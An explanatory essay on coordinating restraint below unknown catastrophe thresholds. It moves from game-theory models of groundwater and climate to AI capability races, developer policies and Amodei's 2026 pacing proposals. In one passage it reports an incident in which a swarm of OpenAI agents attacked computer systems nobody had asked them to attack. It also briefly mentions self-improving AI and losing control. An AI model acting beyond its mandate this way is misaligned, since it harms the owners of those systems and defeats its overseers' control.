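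Barrett found that coordination usually collapses when countries choose once and don't know the threshold. Diekert concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears when people can learn over time. But the two users in his model still apply the pivotal rule, and uncertainty still makes restraint harder. If they knew the threshold, staying at it would be an equilibrium for any threshold above about 18, because taking more would mean certain collapse. When they don't know it, staying at a level they know is safe is an equilibrium only if that level is at least 55.

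Larger groups also find restraint harder, as in Barrett's model. With ten users, each has only a tenth of the supply to lose, and staying put is an equilibrium only if the known safe level is at least about 68. Starting from 60, ten users would go to 72 and accept a 31 per cent risk of collapse, while twenty would go to 94 and accept an 86 per cent risk.

The users can also keep drawing the same amount every year at no extra risk, whereas countries that want to hold the concentration of carbon dioxide at its present level have to cut their emissions deeply.

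### Why they experiment only once

If users choose to stay where they are this year, they learn nothing, so they face the same decision next year. If a step were worth taking next year, it would have been worth taking this year, when its benefits would start sooner. A group that decides to stay therefore never moves again.

Splitting a step doesn't help either, since the total risk is the same. Suppose a single owner draws 40 units from the same reservoir. Staying at 40 is worth 400 units of present water, going straight to 53.3 is worth 426.7, and going there in two equal steps is worth 425.3. The two-step plan postpones part of the risk but also part of the gain, and Diekert proves that delaying the gain loses more than delaying the risk saves whenever the last step is worth taking.

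The same logic applies outside environmental economics. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) considers an online platform whose user leaves for good if the platform goes beyond what that user will tolerate. If this limit is fixed, the platform's best policy is to choose one level and keep to it, rather than start low and push gradually until it finds the limit.

Climate policy looks more gradual in *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), which models a single policymaker who learns about a climate threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. In the simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C. Diekert points to two features of the model that can explain why the learning takes many periods.

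An economy cannot change its capital stock overnight, so it approaches any new level of emissions slowly. Even someone who would prefer one large step must therefore take a series of small ones. This also makes the overall plan slightly more cautious, because the decision maker becomes less willing to take risks after each step that doesn't cross the threshold. If the reservoir's single owner could add only 5 units a year, they would stop at 52.8 instead of 53.3.

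The other is that crossing the threshold does more damage the further one goes past it. Small steps then help by limiting the overshoot. Diekert tests this with a version in which saltwater stops the reservoir from refilling but leaves whatever water the users have not yet drawn. A single owner approaches the final level in several steps. Two users take only one step, unless they value next year's water at 99.8 per cent or more of this year's. Neither user counts the other's share of the extra damage, so together they go too far and too fast.

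Diekert acknowledges that few real resources either collapse or become permanently stable after one step toward the threshold. Part of the reason may be that most resources don't refill completely each year. In a shared mine whose shafts could cave in, for example, the threat restrains users only at first, because as the ore runs low they would extract less than the dangerous amount anyway.

### Whether users trust each other to stop

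There is also an aggressive equilibrium. If each user expects the others to claim all the remaining water, collapse is certain and holding back saves nothing. In Diekert's description of this equilibrium, every user plans to take an equal part of the untried water. With only two users, however, holding back can still be worthwhile under that plan. If 60 units are safe and the other user plans to add 20, a user who adds nothing has an even chance of sharing 80 units from next year on. That is worth 210 in total, compared with 50 for joining in and emptying the reservoir.

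In an example with ten users who care less about the future, Diekert finds that a user does better by being cautious over a wide range of safe levels, even if the user sees a 50 per cent chance that all the others will be aggressive. Below a safe level of about a fifth of the total, the two equilibria merge and the users empty the reservoir immediately.

Users might do better still if they could respond to each other's past actions. They could agree on the step that is best for the group and threaten to empty the reservoir the following year if anyone took more. Diekert notes that this threat is weak, because if someone took more than agreed without crossing the threshold, everybody would rather renegotiate than carry it out.

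Laboratory evidence is less encouraging about trust, though it comes from simpler situations. Diekert discusses a 2013 experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which people made one-off claims on a resource of uncertain size. The game had a cautious and a dangerous equilibrium, and participants failed to coordinate on the cautious one, although it was better for everyone. Diekert suspects that they may not have been able to communicate, in which case distrust, and not only a taste for risk, could explain the result.

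Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) had groups share a resource that might undergo a regime shift, an abrupt change in how an ecosystem works, if they used too much of it. The chance that overuse would cause the shift was 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. Groups were about equally likely to overuse the resource at each level. But when the shift was certain or highly likely, they seemed more willing to agree on a common strategy at the start, and early agreement predicted success in avoiding the shift. The experiment varied how likely it was that crossing the threshold would do harm, so it doesn't test whether people take a single step toward a threshold they cannot locate and then stop.

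### When harm takes time to appear

Saltwater can take years to reach a well, and until it does, users cannot tell from the well whether they have crossed the threshold.

Suppose the two users have just moved from 40 to 60 units, with a one-in-three chance of having crossed the threshold. If they have, saltwater reaches the wells with a 10 per cent chance each year. The chance that they have crossed it falls only slowly as nothing happens:

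| Years without saltwater | Chance that they have already crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 6% |

If harm were immediate, one year without harm would have reduced the chance to zero. Two groups that both draw 60 units can face very different dangers when harm is delayed, depending on how recently each reached that level.

Delay also makes it more tempting to draw more. Suppose two users have drawn 60 units for long enough to be sure that level is safe. If collapse were immediate, a user who took one more unit would face an expected loss of 6.75. If saltwater instead has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year after the threshold is crossed, that user can expect to keep the supply for some time, and the expected loss falls to 3.55. That is less than the gain of about 5.4, so staying at 60 is no longer an equilibrium. Taking one more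 unit remains worthwhile until the safe level reaches about 70, compared with 55 if collapse were immediate.

Diekert argues that people would still experiment only once. Nobody can undo earlier steps, so he treats the danger they left behind as an outside risk that makes the future less certain. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, reach a different conclusion for a single decision-maker. They find that the best policy depends on the danger left by past experiments, which they measure and call the legacy of the past, and that experimenting can stop and later resume. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Salanié and Liski, 2019), found that rapid experiments can give way to cautious periods of waiting to see what happens.

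The argument for experimenting once seems to require immediate harm. It assumes that a group that stays put will face the same decision next year. When harm is delayed, a year without harm changes what the group believes about its earlier steps even if nobody moves, so next year's decision is different. Diekert's formula allows the outside risk to vary from year to year, but his claim that learning is otherwise unchanged does not account for this change in beliefs.

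Tankov (2025) models a society that doesn't know how much more carbon it can emit before a tipping point and can't be sure whether it has already passed that point. The best policy in this model alternates between strict and lax periods, depending on how likely people think it is that they have passed it.

### When staying put is also dangerous

Some recent models have no fixed threshold to discover. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), regions choose their emissions and whether to join a climate coalition. Above a certain temperature, tipping can happen at any time, with a probability that depends on the temperature. Holding the temperature steady at such a level doesn't remove the risk, and a long period without tipping doesn't prove that the level is safe.

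*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar danger between two competing firms, such as AI developers. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, while a known level of safety rises at a slower, fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Pausing leaves the technology as advanced as before, so the risk continues until safety catches up, but unlike the regions in the climate model, the firms can end the danger by waiting.

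Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year without risk. If the risk is the same however far they exceed the safe level, both prefer keeping pace with safety to racing together once the disaster rate exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Each firm is more tempted to race ahead alone than this comparison suggests, because it would also take profit from its rival.

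Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the coordination games with a known threshold. When it is high, only pacing is. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough.

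These results assume that each firm can see how far the other has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms deploy each advance after a fixed delay, and until then it stays hidden and produces neither profit nor risk. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes pacing harder to sustain.

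## Unknown thresholds of dangerous AI capability, 2023 to 2026

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms that always know how far they can advance without risk. Real AI developers don't have this information, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it causes a catastrophe.

The thresholds that developers publish are policy thresholds, which are set in advance. Developers or lawmakers choose an ability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack, and require stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The danger level, by contrast, is the unknown capability at which a catastrophe would happen. It corresponds to the threshold in Barrett's treaty model, and restraint corresponds to the contribution.

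### Lines that developers draw

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

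On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the definition. OpenAI thus took more than three weeks to decide whether one model met a threshold that it had defined itself.

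OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections because of the model's cyber capabilities. Crossing the line therefore triggered precautions, but OpenAI did not claim to have learned how much more capability would lead to a catastrophe. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the precautions might flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it.

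Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar system called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes it as a list of safeguards that the company must add as models reach specified levels of capability and risk.

The danger level may not be fixed. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on the tools and access a model has, and a model that is harmless behind good safeguards might be dangerous without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a group can stay safe either by advancing less or by raising the capability level at which models become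 dangerous, whereas players in most of the threshold games could not move the threshold.

Amodei's own estimates concern when AI might become dangerous. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast depends on how fast developers advance as well as on the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous.

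### Two models of a dangerous race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They wrote this model before their one with a known safety level. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh compare this risk to a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. Their most extreme example is an AI that starts improving itself rapidly beyond such a point and causes human extinction.

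Each firm weighs the growth in its own profits against the risk of losing them. Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if a firm advances alone, but by only 5 per cent if both advance, because each takes business from the other. The yearly risk of disaster rises as the technology improves. Together the firms would do best to stop when the risk reaches 5 per cent, but under Fudenberg and Koh's rule they continue until it reaches 20 per cent. At that point a firm can safely stop first, since its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

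Each firm again follows the pivotal rule, comparing its own gain with its own expected loss. McBride and Barrett studied what happens when uncertainty grows and the average threshold stays the same, but this model doesn't cover that case. If the disaster rate is constant, the unknown threshold follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation always equals its average. A higher rate therefore lowers both the average threshold and the uncertainty about it, and the two effects can't be separated within the model.

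*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a different uncertainty, about how capable the competitors are. Two states race to build a military technology, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, but a winner with safety level s avoids disaster with probability s. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose.

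If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose

s = 1/(2ηw),

up to a maximum of 1, where w is the rate at which extra safety reduces the chance of winning. When w is 1 and η is 0.5, both states choose complete safety. When η is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, both choose 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half of the time. The states know exactly what risk they are choosing, and accept it because they fear losing.

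States racing to build AI compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race less risky than keeping them private, unless a small lead is nearly enough to win.

The first atomic bomb involved both kinds of uncertainty. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some members worried until after the first test. The project favoured speed partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got.

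### Five developers and ten possible danger levels

Both of these models have two competitors, and neither model has many small advances that add up to a catastrophe, the way emissions do in Barrett's model. The next example applies his reasoning to AI. It is an illustration, not a published model, and Barrett and Dannenberg did not test it in their experiments.

In a simple model, five developers each decide once whether to take another step in capability. A developer that takes the step gains g. The danger depends on the total number of steps, perhaps because each one gives criminals another tool or gives other developers something to copy. The threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of steps from one to ten. If the total reaches it, each developer loses 6g.

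| | Danger level within ten steps | Danger level within the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk from one step | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Gain to the developer | g | g |
| Expected loss to that developer | 0.6g | 1.2g |
| Expected loss to all five | 3g | 6g |
| Self-interested choice | advance | hold back |
| Resulting payoff to each | −2g | 0 |

With ten possible levels, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 0.4g on balance by taking a step, whatever the others do, but the other four can expect to lose 2.4g between them as a result. If all five advance, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and each gains g but can expect to lose 3g.

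Halving the range doubles the added risk of each step, which then outweighs the developer's gain, so all five hold back without any agreement. In this example, a developer benefits from taking a step only if the range is wider than six steps, because the loss is six times the gain. For the five together, a step is worth taking only if the range is wider than 30 steps. Between six and 30 steps, each developer advances although the group would be better off if nobody did.

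Which half of the range remains also matters. If the danger level turns out to lie between the sixth step and the tenth, all five developers can advance safely and earn g each. If each half is equally likely, learning which one contains the danger level raises each developer's average payoff from −2g to 0.5g, a gain of 2.5g, which is more than the g it earns from a safe step. If scientists instead narrow the range to the third through seventh steps, two developers can advance safely, but the five still have to settle which two.

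Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the numbers. The forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the label fits only if each side prefers to build AI whatever the other does. The post's discussion also covers Deadlock, where the risk is so low that both sides prefer racing to a joint pause. In the five-developer example, this happens when the range is wider than 30 steps.

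### What an honest adviser would report

With these numbers, if the danger level may be anywhere in the ten-step range, each of the five developers adds 0.4g to its expected payoff by taking the step, whether or not the others advance.

A report that ended there would be misleading, because the step also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and most of the expected harm falls on others. If the other four developers receive the same advice and follow it, the client ends up with −2g. An agreement that held all five developers back would be worth 2g to the client, five times its gain from the step.

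The adviser should also explain that the recommendation would change if there were evidence that the danger level lies within the next five steps, or reason to think that the client would lose more than 10g in a catastrophe. It would be dishonest to call the step safe because it is profitable, or to say that the client can prevent a catastrophe by holding back alone when the other four steps still carry a 40 per cent risk.

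An adviser who wants a developer to hold back may be tempted to claim a narrower range for the threshold than the evidence supports. This could work once, but a developer that finds out will discount later warnings, which will then give it less reason to hold back.

### If only the leader can cross the line

In *Racing to Ruin*, only the more advanced firm's technology affects the risk, so a rival that is almost as advanced adds nothing to it. This makes restraint a weakest-link good, because the developer that holds back least determines the risk for everyone.

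The five-developer example needs two changes to fit this case. First, the danger depends on how far the most advanced developer has gone, and all five start at the same point. Second, a developer that takes a step gains g entirely at its rivals' expense, so each of the other four loses g/4. The table shows how taking a step changes a developer's own payoff.

| | Danger level within ten steps | Danger level within the first five |
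|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has stepped | +0.4g | −0.2g |
| Another developer has stepped | +g | +g |

Following adds no risk, since another developer has already advanced the frontier that far. With the wide range, every developer advances, the gains cancel out, and each has an expected loss of 0.6g. With the narrow range, no developer wants to advance first, but each wants to follow if another does. There are therefore two equilibria: one in which all hold back, and one in which all advance and each has a loss of 1.2g.

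When every developer's steps counted toward the threshold, narrowing the range of possible thresholds was enough to make each developer stop. When only the leader's steps count, narrowing the range produces a coordination game in which each developer must also trust the other four to stop. A single developer that underestimates the danger can lead all the others to continue.

A larger catastrophe doesn't deter followers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, contrary to common intuition, the prospect of a large enough disaster wouldn't restrain the race, because a loss shared by everyone cancels out of the conditions that determine when competitors move, leaving the fear that a rival will get there first. In the five-developer example, the loss cancels out for followers, who face the same danger whether they step or not, but not for a developer deciding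 whether to go first while the others wait, since its own step creates the risk.

### Late, unequal and enormous losses

Some harms might appear long after the step that caused them, for example if someone steals a model and misuses it years later. As with the reservoir, this delay makes another step more tempting. If the delay reduces the loss from 6g to 4g in today's terms, halving the range raises the expected loss from a step to only 0.8g, so all five developers still advance.

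Developers may also have different amounts to lose. Suppose that steps add up again, but one developer would lose 12g in a catastrophe and each of the others would lose 4.5g. The average is still 6g. With the narrow range, taking a step adds 2.4g to the first developer's expected loss, compared with 0.9g for each of the others. The first holds back and the other four advance, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A developer might have less to lose because it is small and has little business at risk, or because it expects the harm to fall mainly on other countries.

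Being behind does not always make a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the state that is behind uses the risky version only if it catches up.

The example also leaves out people who aren't developers. The group's loss of 3g from a step includes only the losses of the five companies, and the public's loss could be many times larger. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, although the people who run it can lose their lives. Fudenberg and Koh's later paper on pacing also counts only lost profits, and notes that firms would restrain themselves more easily if they took social losses into account.

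Developers can have reason to hold back without an agreement if they would lose enough in a catastrophe. If each would lose 20g, a step would carry an expected loss of 2g even with ten possible danger levels. When steps add up, any loss above 10g is enough to justify restraint.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a country with no rival would pause if its loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times its gain from success. But the model also includes a winner's advantage, which leaves a country worse off if a rival finishes first. Whether a huge potential loss leads a country to pause therefore depends partly on how much it fears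 its rival's success.

A stake of that size could also lead to conflict. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, another forum post, argues that the point at which AI would let one state dominate the others may become clear only in hindsight, which gives rivals a reason to attack before anyone reaches it. States want to stop a rival from crossing this threshold, and uncertainty about its location makes them act earlier. The post has no formal model, so it does not estimate how strong this pressure would be.

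### Agreeing on a limit

Developers could agree to stop at a stated capability limit even if they do not know what level is dangerous. The limit would give them a common target, and they could penalize any developer that crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended this approach for countries facing an unknown climate threshold, with trade restrictions as the penalty.

In the original five-developer example, a penalty slightly above 0.4g deters a step, although the group loses 3g from that step. If others detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.8g. The other developers could also impose the penalty themselves. If each complying developer withdraws cooperation worth 0.15g from any that does not comply, holding back is the better choice for a developer once at least three others comply. Everyone complying and nobody complying are then both equilibria.

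Choosing the limit requires some judgement about where the range of possible danger levels begins. In the example, the best limit is no further steps, because the group loses more from each one than it gains. A limit four steps further on would leave a 40 per cent risk even if every developer complied, and it might encourage developers to go right up to it. Players in the Colorado experiment gave more when the instructions named a level that really was safe, but a legal limit on AI would not be guaranteed to be safe.

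The parties must also be able to measure whatever they limit. A capability limit is closer to what matters, but developers may learn only after training that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's weeks of uncertainty about Astra show how hard that can be to judge. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to state in advance, but it would become less accurate as better methods got more capability from the same amount, and it would still need inspections. Bradley Olson and Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal quote a June 2026 Anthropic post: "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

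That post said a pause would make sense only if it were widely respected, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls such a condition "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse.

The objection applies to promises that require every rival to join, but this condition can also make joining attractive. Suppose a binding contract takes effect only if all five developers sign, so each signature is pivotal. A developer that signs can expect 0 instead of −2g, and it risks nothing if another refuses. Without a binding contract, each developer would gain 0.4g by breaking its promise if the others kept theirs.

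When the risk depends on the total of all developers' steps, an agreement can be worthwhile even if most developers stay out. If two of the five hold back together, each gives up g but avoids 1.2g in expected loss. An agreement among four would reduce the risk from 50 to 10 per cent. When the risk depends only on the leading developer, however, an agreement doesn't reduce it if an outsider takes the same step.

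An agreement between the leading AI companies could still hold back progress at the frontier until others catch up. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate that progress and predicts that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, those two companies could delay progress for some time without anyone else joining the agreement.

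### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access similar to an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should also set voluntary standards while laws are being written, and that evaluators would make this work better. Some of the coordination he wants would need government support because it is legally difficult.

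The evaluators matter because restraint depends on what rivals can see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it is short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, they overshoot by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

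Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would stop if the other did but suspects that the other might be a reckless type that never will. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Better monitoring can then worsen outcomes before it improves them, because a firm that can quickly check on its rival is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Evaluators who report slowly might therefore do less good than one would expect from their access.

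That access also seems to have fallen short of the original promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but don't treat them fully like employees, partly to protect intellectual property.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could increase the risk of people losing control.

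A waiting period slows the growth of capability without capping it. If the danger level is fixed, advancing more slowly doesn't change the total risk of reaching any given level of capability, as in Diekert's reservoir example. Waiting helps only if people use the time to find out where the danger lies or to make higher levels of capability safe. Amodei bases his case on this. He says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models are worth studying. In the five-developer example, a joint delay that revealed which half of the range contained the danger level would be worthwhile if each developer lost less than 2.5g by waiting.

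Safety thresholds would instead let capability rise only as safety improves. This resembles the known safety level in Fudenberg and Koh's later race, but someone still has to judge when a real system is safe enough. Their model also suggests a reason not to delay, because two tied firms pause if they are slightly above the safe level but keep racing if they are too far above it.

Anthropic has begun with smaller steps itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. It also says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters, that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

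A developer in the original example would lose 0.4g by holding back alone, so such steps need another explanation. Anthropic may expect to lose more from a catastrophe than its rivals expect to lose, or it may gain something from restraint. Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits, and that other companies then copy the practices. If this benefit were worth more than 0.4g, a developer would gain overall by holding back alone.

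Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but that is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, a change in a stock index forced some funds to buy the shares that day. The same post argues that nobody outside the company can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished. Because rivals cannot check the announcement, it gives them little reason to slow down too.

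Governments have had mixed reactions to the global step. According to the Algorithmic Bridge article, President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei has since welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help both countries learn about dangers but doesn't limit what either one builds.

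Some American lawmakers want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still opposes a pause. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

Only the concern about authoritarian states is a coordination problem, and a universal pause would remove it. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included all relevant parties. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, and that Amodei said he would prefer that too. In November Amodei called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. If he would now reject even a universal pause, he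 disagrees with the lawmakers about how close the danger is and how far safeguards can push it back. Better enforcement would not resolve that disagreement.
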